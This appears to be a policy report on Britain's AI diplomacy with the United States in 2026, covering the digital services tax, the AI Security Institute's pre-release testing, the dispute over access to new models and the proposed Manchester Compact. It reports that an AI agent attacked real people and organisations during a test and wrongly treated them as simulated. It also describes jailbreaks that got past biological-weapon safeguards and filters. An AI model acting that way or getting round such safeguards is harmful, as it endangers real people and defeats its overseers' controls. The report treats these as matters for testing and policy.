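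Britain has conceded less than this suggests. It reached an agreement with the EU on food and plant-health rules in November 2026, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. Such agreements normally require Britain to follow EU standards, which would make it harder to admit American products that the EU bans. Britain has also tightened its online safety rules despite American pressure, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The US Embassy responded to Britain's June 2026 ban on social media for under-16s by warning that the rules would burden American companies.

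The digital services tax looks more vulnerable. It takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), from the campaign group Tax Justice UK, says Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over it in April 2026. After the June threat of 100% tariffs, American officials insisted in August that they were not bluffing, and Britain signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood, citing Politico, adds that the government intended to replace the tax once an international solution was in place, not simply to abolish it.

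Andy Burnham became prime minister in July after suggesting that his government would regulate technology companies more firmly. Days earlier, British diplomats had reassured Trump administration officials that Burnham would not target American companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). They gave this assurance before Washington had imposed any new penalty.

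By late October 2026, negotiations on the Tech Prosperity Deal had only partly resumed. Talks had restarted in February, but in July Chatham House still described the deal as reportedly on hold, and Kirkwood found no agreement on the tax or online safety. Meanwhile, companies had abandoned some of the investments they announced with the deal.

### Trade, defence or AI?

Allies have made their clearest concessions on digital rules because they depend on trade with the United States. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, so Trump had enough leverage without mentioning AI. Britain also hinted at concessions on its own tax after a tariff threat.

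Defence has had a less direct influence. Sabine Weyand, then the Commission's most senior trade official, acknowledged after the 2025 tariff agreement that Europe's need for American security guarantees had pushed it to settle quickly. That dependence probably also shaped what the EU promised on digital trade, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the tariffs. Britain and the United States continued to cooperate on defence while the Tech Prosperity Deal was stuck, and they announced a defence AI agreement in September 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*). Washington therefore does not always make military cooperation wait for concessions on tax.

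Britain's postponement of its AI bill is the concession most directly about AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June they delayed it again, by at least a year, in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Ministers had other reasons to hesitate, including a bitter dispute between AI companies and British artists over training data, but they held back mainly to attract American AI companies and please the Trump administration, not because anyone had threatened to cut off access to a model.

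Burnham now hopes to agree common standards with other countries, through the proposed Manchester Compact, before Britain has binding rules for frontier developers. The delay has also discouraged investment. Shehadi reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that OpenAI shelved plans for a British data centre in April 2026 because of high energy prices and uncertainty over copyright law. The postponed bill was supposed to settle the copyright question.

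## How much influence does Britain gain by testing American models?

Britain has no developer to rival Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so it has tried to gain influence over their models by becoming unusually good at testing them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The companies would get expert scrutiny at the taxpayer's expense, and British officials would learn what a model could do before the public could use it.

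techUK (2024) described the institute's role as that of a trusted intermediary, which would pass its findings to policymakers, regulators, companies and other governments. The institute's own website has a larger aim. AISI wants to affect how AI is developed and to shape policy around the world. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and tied it more closely to the security services. Their statement, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among its partners.

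### Money, staff and powers

AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The column also says the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, puts the government's total backing at £360 million. The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget.

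AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and it cannot approve or ban one. It tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to a written answer from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, hear about an incident, or get a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

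These weaknesses had appeared by 2024, when, according to Computer Weekly, another committee of MPs worried about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. The Labour government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated purpose was still to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and ministers have since postponed their AI bill.

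### From access to report

A pre-release test begins when a developer gives AISI access to a model that is nearly ready. The testers try to find out what the model could do without its safeguards, and how hard those safeguards are to get past.

To measure what a model can do, AISI often tests a version with some or all of its safeguards switched off. To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, it builds "ranges", simulated computer networks for the model to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

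To test safeguards, a "red team" poses as a malicious user. A *New York Times* reporter watched four testers ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

AISI sends its findings to the developer and suggests remedies. The developer tries to fix the problems and reports back, and the red team may attack again. AISI publishes some of its results, usually after the model is out. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. Four days is very little time to find a serious flaw, let alone repair it. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published on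 1 December.

The testing itself is risky. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test that gave the models access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The team contained the incident within about an hour of finding it.

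### What the findings have changed

The best evidence of influence concerns safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. AISI had spent months attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. At Anthropic, government testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of defeating a model's safeguards on many different requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their accounts describe specific faults and repairs.

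AISI may also have affected how Anthropic describes its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical report published with the models, raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. AISI had disclosed its July incident, which involved Mythos 5, four weeks earlier. Anthropic had also disclosed its own incidents by then, so AISI's disclosure was at most part of the reason for the change.

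AISI's researchers then reran the test in simulation to study why the model had behaved that way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated people and gave invalid grounds for doing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results. AISI, an outside body with permission to examine the model, had found a problem that affects the whole industry and published it under its own name.

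No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of an AISI finding. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Amazon's researchers, not Britain's, had found the weakness that led to the American cut-off four days earlier.

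Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have copied AISI by setting up similar institutes. The *New York Times* observed in 2026 that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models, with some similarities to the British approach. The executive order of 2 June invited developers to show officials their models early. It also called for a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Britain's example may have influenced the American plans, but alarm about Mythos was probably the stronger influence. The imitation also weakened Britain's position, because an American government with its own testing scheme could insist on testing models first.

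AISI published its most striking result so far on 1 December 2026. With help from the American security firm SpecterOps, it had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not expected any public model to manage this in 2026. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

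The NCSC used the result to warn British organisations. It advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet and fix flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, admitted that the advice was not new but had become more urgent. AISI's warnings also reach the prime minister, and Burnham published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day before the Zero Energy results appeared. Testing has therefore made Britain better informed about American models, which is useful even if it never changes how American companies release them.

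### The September 2026 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Mythos 5.1, again the version with looser safeguards, went only to vetted users, all in the United States, and AISI was not among them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The company did use an outside tester, the American research group METR. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 like any customer once it was on general sale, but the model's safeguards block much of the cyber work that the testers most wanted to examine.

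The omission alarmed officials in London. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account, reports that a government source feared AISI might stop receiving the most advanced models altogether. Some officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though they had no confirmation. Anthropic would not discuss the decision but had said it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access as soon as possible.

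A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release that month. OpenAI's cooperation suggested that the problem was limited to one company or one model.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, made a similar argument in a letter that month to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called. AISI's relations with the committee were already strained. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. De Zoete told the committee that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, so AISI had not been singled out. Mint quotes his assurance that AISI's "trusted relationships"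 let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

If AISI tests every model that marks a real advance, it can miss some of the others without much harm. Anthropic's system card offers some evidence that Mythos 5.1 was not a real advance, since it reports cyber performance that met or exceeded that of Mythos 5, which AISI had tested. But this was Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and AISI could not check it without the model. AISI exists so that the British government does not have to rely on such assessments.

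The officials' suspicion proved well founded. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard.

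Washington had reportedly asked only to test first. This can amount to a ban on British pre-release testing, because a company in a hurry to launch may have no time left for the British once the Americans have finished. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the official's claim of a standing policy, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

The news came out while Burnham was in New York, proposing to other leaders at the United Nations that AISI take a leading role in AI safety. His government replied that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials played down the effect. The two governments were indeed still working together. In July, for instance, their institutes had jointly examined a Chinese model and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of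 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the British government did not deny the American request or say when AISI would receive the new models.

### Access since September

AISI's access recovered within weeks. In October, as the White House dropped its objection, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

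Anthropic's next release supported what he had said. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and AISI had tested their underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, also tested it. AISI began work on the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November. By mid-November, it had therefore had early access to new models from both companies that Washington had asked to hold back.

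Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after only ten weeks as the newest Mythos model. If AISI received it late, the test results would have been little use in deciding how to release it. A short interruption in access can therefore deprive AISI of the chance to influence an entire generation of a model.

### Is Britain hard to exclude?

Britain's expertise gives both the companies and the US government a reason to keep AISI involved. Developers get free testing from specialists whose approval carries some weight with the public, and CAISI gets a much better-funded partner. The quick recovery of access in October is only weak evidence that shutting AISI out was more trouble than it was worth, because the White House has not explained its change of mind. Narayan credited conversations with the Americans and a long relationship built on trust. Britain might have used those diplomatic ties to regain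 access even if its testers had been mediocre.

AISI's exclusion is stronger evidence that testing gives Britain little influence. AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and had more money and staff than its American counterpart, yet Anthropic left it out of testing the next release. As with GPT-5.6 in June, a request from Washington was enough. Anthropic faced no visible penalty, as it still had METR's findings to publish and British ministers did not threaten any response.

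If American developers ended early access, AISI would keep its staff, its ranges and its knowledge of how to break safeguards, and it could go on testing open-weight models. In 2026 it found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI could therefore still warn British hospitals and banks about roughly what American models had been able to do half a year earlier. But it would lose the chance to have faults repaired before launch, which is most of its influence over American developers.

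After questioning AISI and four American developers in October, Byrne's committee of MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, which would replace reliance on developers' permission with legal powers. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that a new regulator, separate from AISI, would be able to demand independent checks of safety claims and to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The separation matters because the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had argued that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Developers might show less to a body that could punish them. The government has not committed itself. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

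A legal right to test would help when a developer wanted British customers but was reluctant to let AISI see its model. However, it would have the same limits as the EU's AI Act. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, and if Washington kept a model from British testers, the regulator could only respond by keeping it from British customers too.

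## Can Britain broker international rules for frontier AI?

British law cannot govern a model that an American company keeps within the United States, but an international agreement could if the United States joined it. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, is therefore seeking one through the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. He wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. He has a reasonable chance of securing voluntary technical standards, but is very unlikely to get an agreement that binds the United States.

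### From Bletchley to Chapel Hill

Britain began well as a convener. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm and that governments should study the danger together. Neither the declaration nor the developers' promise to let governments test their models was binding. But both the United States and China signed the declaration, which is still the best evidence that Britain can bring them into the same talks.

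Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No summit has produced a more concrete promise, but nobody could enforce it, and several companies had published nothing by the deadline nine months later. China's government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

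The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt more with investment and public benefit than with catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States declined. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Many observers assumed Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recommended a narrower effort focused on security risks, with other states helping to build consensus between the major powers.

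More governments have signed AI summit declarations as the safety commitments in them have weakened. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. It was again voluntary, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session on safety at which Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, warned that existing rules were fragmented and not binding enough.

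The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to produce its own agreement. The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, commits its supporters to invest in training workers for an economy that uses AI, "on a voluntary basis". It includes no duties on safety, testing or incident reporting. Burnham has also chosen the G20 and the word "compact", but for a much more demanding purpose.

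Researchers disagree about how promising the G20 is as a forum. Turobov (2025), of Cambridge University, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never used the language of race or rivalry. Turobov concludes that the G20 has quietly built up cooperation and insulated it from great-power rivalry. Chatham House, however, counts the G20 among the bodies that have made no substantial progress on governing AI. Both can be right, because rivals can easily agree on cooperative language when it commits neither of them to concessions.

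### The Manchester Compact

In New York in September 2026, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, Burnham told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In his speech he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026), a Danish agency report, quotes him as seeking shared principles and standards that would secure "transparency and access". He wanted the agreement to provide access to models, but Britain would also need that access to act as a broker.

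President Trump was unlikely to be receptive. He had recently called warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "HOAX", and Mint reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown because China might gain ground. Burnham planned to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

The proposal became more urgent in late November, when a cyberattack took services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying an analysis by Politico, reports that he then asked AISI to set out its gravest concerns in a letter, in time for his appearance before a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

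AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter, dated 29 November. They wrote that AI developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

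The prime minister chose the timing of the letter and asked for the worst news, so it isn't a neutral survey of the evidence. But AISI had measurements to support it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. A summit a year away is a long time to wait at either rate, because the length of task would grow almost threefold in that year at the slower rate and more than fivefold at the faster one.

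In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- People can keep AI under control, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

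Some of these would be easier to agree on than others. Washington could accept the promise of public benefit now, since it resembles the Prosperity Compact. Incident reporting is the most practical, because the EU already requires it and OpenAI has asked to report incidents to the US government. Britain would gain the most from independent checks, because AISI would no longer need a developer's goodwill if the United States guaranteed testers access. Human control is the most important but the least ready to become a rule. AISI's letter casts doubt on whether anyone yet knows how to ensure it for much more capable systems.

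Downing Street has not proposed a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. It promised that AISI would publish details of new technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami later in December 2026. Enikos reports that British officials expect Burnham to speak about AI there but do not expect a separate session on technology. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, expects officials to outline an agreement at meetings between December and March, with detailed talks during 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of the Manchester summit as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham told MPs that this would be too late to agree safeguards.

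Some people in government have a two-stage plan. Britain would begin with technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal international agreement would come later, if at all, because the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, warned that even complete standards would take years to develop.

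Others doubt that Britain has much of a plan. Officials and advisers reportedly worked on the four principles over the weekend before Burnham presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks they need much more work, and one Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

### Would rivals accept a British certifier?

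*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) explains how a middle power might gain influence between the United States and China. The argument starts from the fact that even a person who holds a model's weights usually cannot tell why it gave a particular answer, so inspecting the weights cannot prove that the model is safe. Similarly, drug regulators sometimes approve medicines that nobody fully understands, and rely on clinical trials, records and monitoring after a drug goes on sale. If governments treat AI in the same way, the public will have to trust the organisations that run the tests.

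Rival governments have good reason to distrust each other's tests. A third country with technical skill and working relations with both could test models, certify the results and help reconcile their rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and gives South Korea, Singapore and India as examples. They keep their options open by delaying commitments and siding with one power on some questions but not others, and they propose rules that both powers can accept.

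Britain has the technical skill, and Mint argues that AISI also benefits from having no commercial conflicts of interest and some distance from Silicon Valley. But Beijing would care more about AISI's independence from Washington. Britain shares intelligence with the United States and depends on it for nuclear missiles, and in July 2026 AISI assessed a Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that whatever AISI learned about unreleased Chinese models would soon reach the American government.

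An ally can still be a useful mediator. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a government is more likely to believe unwelcome news about its opponent from a mediator on its own side. If AISI reported that a Chinese developer was keeping a promise, Washington might believe it more readily than the same report from a neutral country. But Beijing would have no such reason to trust AISI's reports on American developers.

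The release of the American hostages in Tehran in January 1981 shows how governments can divide these roles. The United States and Iran would not deal with each other directly, so Algeria mediated. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, which released the money once Algeria had certified that the hostages had left Iran. Iran accepted an American ally to hold the money, but Algeria was not aligned with either side. Similarly, Britain could develop test methods for an AI agreement while India or Singapore certified the results.

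Access is the more serious weakness. The White House temporarily blocked AISI from testing new American models in September 2026, the same month Burnham offered Britain as a broker. A certifier that one party can shut out at will has little to offer the other. Britain can test the many models that Chinese developers publish, but it has no assured access to their unreleased ones.

Testing finished models would not be enough to police the danger Burnham emphasises, which is AI improving itself without human direction. A certifier would have to find out what happens inside a laboratory during research and training. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that Britain should develop technology for checking compliance with AI agreements, as inspectors did for nuclear ones. Its author runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on such technology, and discloses this interest. The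 idea still suits Britain's position, because both powers could take apart a British measuring device to check how it worked, and would need to trust Britain less than if Britain judged compliance itself.

Britain's best opportunity may be to work with the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed testing, auditing and independent evaluators, and Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he announced the guardrails. On 4 December representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia came to London for the launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held in September. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who attributes the king's success partly to the prestige of Buckingham Palace and partly to Britain's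 independence of spirit. The principles call for AI to be safe, honest and under human control, but they are not binding, and the companies may still do as the White House asks.

### Agreements with the United States, Canada and India

Britain has meanwhile made agreements with individual countries. On 22 September, the day of the UN speech, Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. The partnership is meant to help the two countries' forces work together, apply AI to defence and protect critical infrastructure, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). None of those aims concerns rules for AI developers or British access to their models. Some British policymakers fear that the partnership deepens the country's dependence on an ally they do not trust.

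The agreement with Canada is closer to the compact's purpose. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, renews a 2024 arrangement between the two countries' safety institutes. They will work on compatible security standards, share information about frontier models (partly through Five Eyes intelligence channels), and hold regular exchanges on how to test them. They will only "explore" swapping staff and coordinating tests. If American developers excluded AISI again, Canada could not provide the missing models, because it depends on the same companies.

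Britain's agreements with India are broader and less concerned with safety. The two governments launched a technology security initiative in 2024 and announced a joint AI centre in October 2025, mainly for applied research in fields such as health and climate. Narayan, the AI minister, went to Delhi in December 2026 to speak at an AI summit, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. India would be a valuable partner for the compact because it belongs to the G20 and could reassure governments that see Britain as an American proxy.

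In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised to work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But when Norway and Finland led a joint call in September for measures to control frontier models, Britain did not sign. Twenty countries and the EU did, including Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the absence noticeable. Ministers may have wanted to avoid annoying Trump before asking for his support. If so, Britain gave up a place in an existing coalition to improve its chances of forming another, which may never happen.

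### The precedent of 2009

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did when Britain last chaired the G20. Brown hosted its leaders in London in April 2009, during the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. They set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the world's financial system, and promised stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Central bankers and regulators then wrote the Basel III rules, which raised the requirement for the best-quality capital from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new buffer.

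Neither the board nor the Basel standards have legal force. Governments write the standards into their own laws, and officials from other countries check those laws and publish their findings. In 2014 they judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant". Banks everywhere still hold far more capital than they did before the crisis. This is the best argument for Burnham's approach, because it shows that voluntary international standards can change how powerful companies behave if national regulators enforce them.

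Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. The disaster had already happened, and it had begun in the United States, so Washington wanted new rules as well. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could likewise lead governments to coordinate on AI. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary in July 2026, argued that the world must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" (The National, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns*, 2026). She is right that waiting is dangerous, but governments can be slow to act even after a catastrophe. They did not conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

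Governments also had a shared interest in financial stability that they may not have in AI. GZERO Media advocates "techno-prudentialism", which means governing AI as regulators govern finance, by limiting risks to the whole system without stifling innovation. It notes that the United States, China and Europe work together in financial institutions despite their quarrels, because a collapse would spread to all of them. The harm from an AI that escaped human control would also cross borders. But a bank's recklessness gives its government no military advantage, whereas a government may tolerate AI risks at home for fear of losing its lead.

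The 2009 reforms built on existing institutions and powers. Bank supervisors had been meeting in Basel since the 1970s, and Britain regulated one of the world's two largest financial centres, so Brown could offer to apply new rules to banks that mattered to other countries. Burnham cannot make a similar offer on AI, because no British company rivals OpenAI. Britain has waited for Washington even in finance, where the Bank of England postponed the last part of Basel III until January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do.

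Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs both the United States and China on board. A binding agreement does need both, but technical standards could begin with fewer countries. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain would need something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on how to test a model or report an incident, but without the United States it would lack the government with authority over the leading developers.

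### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Burnham has decided to seek common international principles before introducing an AI law in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has set no timetable for the law. Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive law in September, and the government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Narayan is also reluctant. He argued that he should not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought this overstated the law. The law does not ban training, but a developer that copies protected work without permission risks being sued.

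On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the case for waiting. He argued that frontier models come from the United States and, somewhat later, China, so no other country can make them safe by passing a law. He warned that if Britain forced developers to submit to testing, it might lose access to their models and have "no one to regulate", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He also said the United States "would have to be part of" any pause in development, according to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*.

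Critics want the government to act now. The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the binding rules Labour promised in 2024, a sensible pledge when the dangers were mostly hypothetical, are overdue now that the dangers no longer are. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

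Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop dangerous research in California, and a small market should be careful about making demands that no larger market makes. But his warning about access is less convincing for modest rules. American developers still sell their models in the EU, which since August has been able to demand information from them and fine them. Going without a law has not protected Britain's access either. Washington cut off Fable in June, and Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1.

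Waiting also weakens Burnham's position as a broker. Britain can bind a developer without another government's consent only through domestic law, which the G20 cannot impose. Any agreement the leaders reach in Manchester will need national laws to enforce it, as Basel III did. If Britain already required developers to report serious incidents, it could show other governments a working example and would have a rule to enforce even if the summit failed. Narayan said in October that the government would consider how to use legislation for this purpose. Such a law would cover only companies that do business in Britain, but it would make part of Burnham's second guardrail a legal duty without waiting for Trump or Xi Jinping.

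## What do allies have that the United States needs?

British ministers fear that a firm law would lose them access to American models, and Britain has little to withhold in return. Allies as a group have much more, since American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, adds critical minerals, infrastructure and talent to what the United States needs partners for. Allies could in principle trade these assets for access to models or a say in how companies release them, but Washington has been much better at controlling allied exports than allies have been at bargaining with them.

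### What allies supply

The market shares below are approximate figures for 2025. The replacement times are rough estimates, based where possible on how long similar projects have taken.

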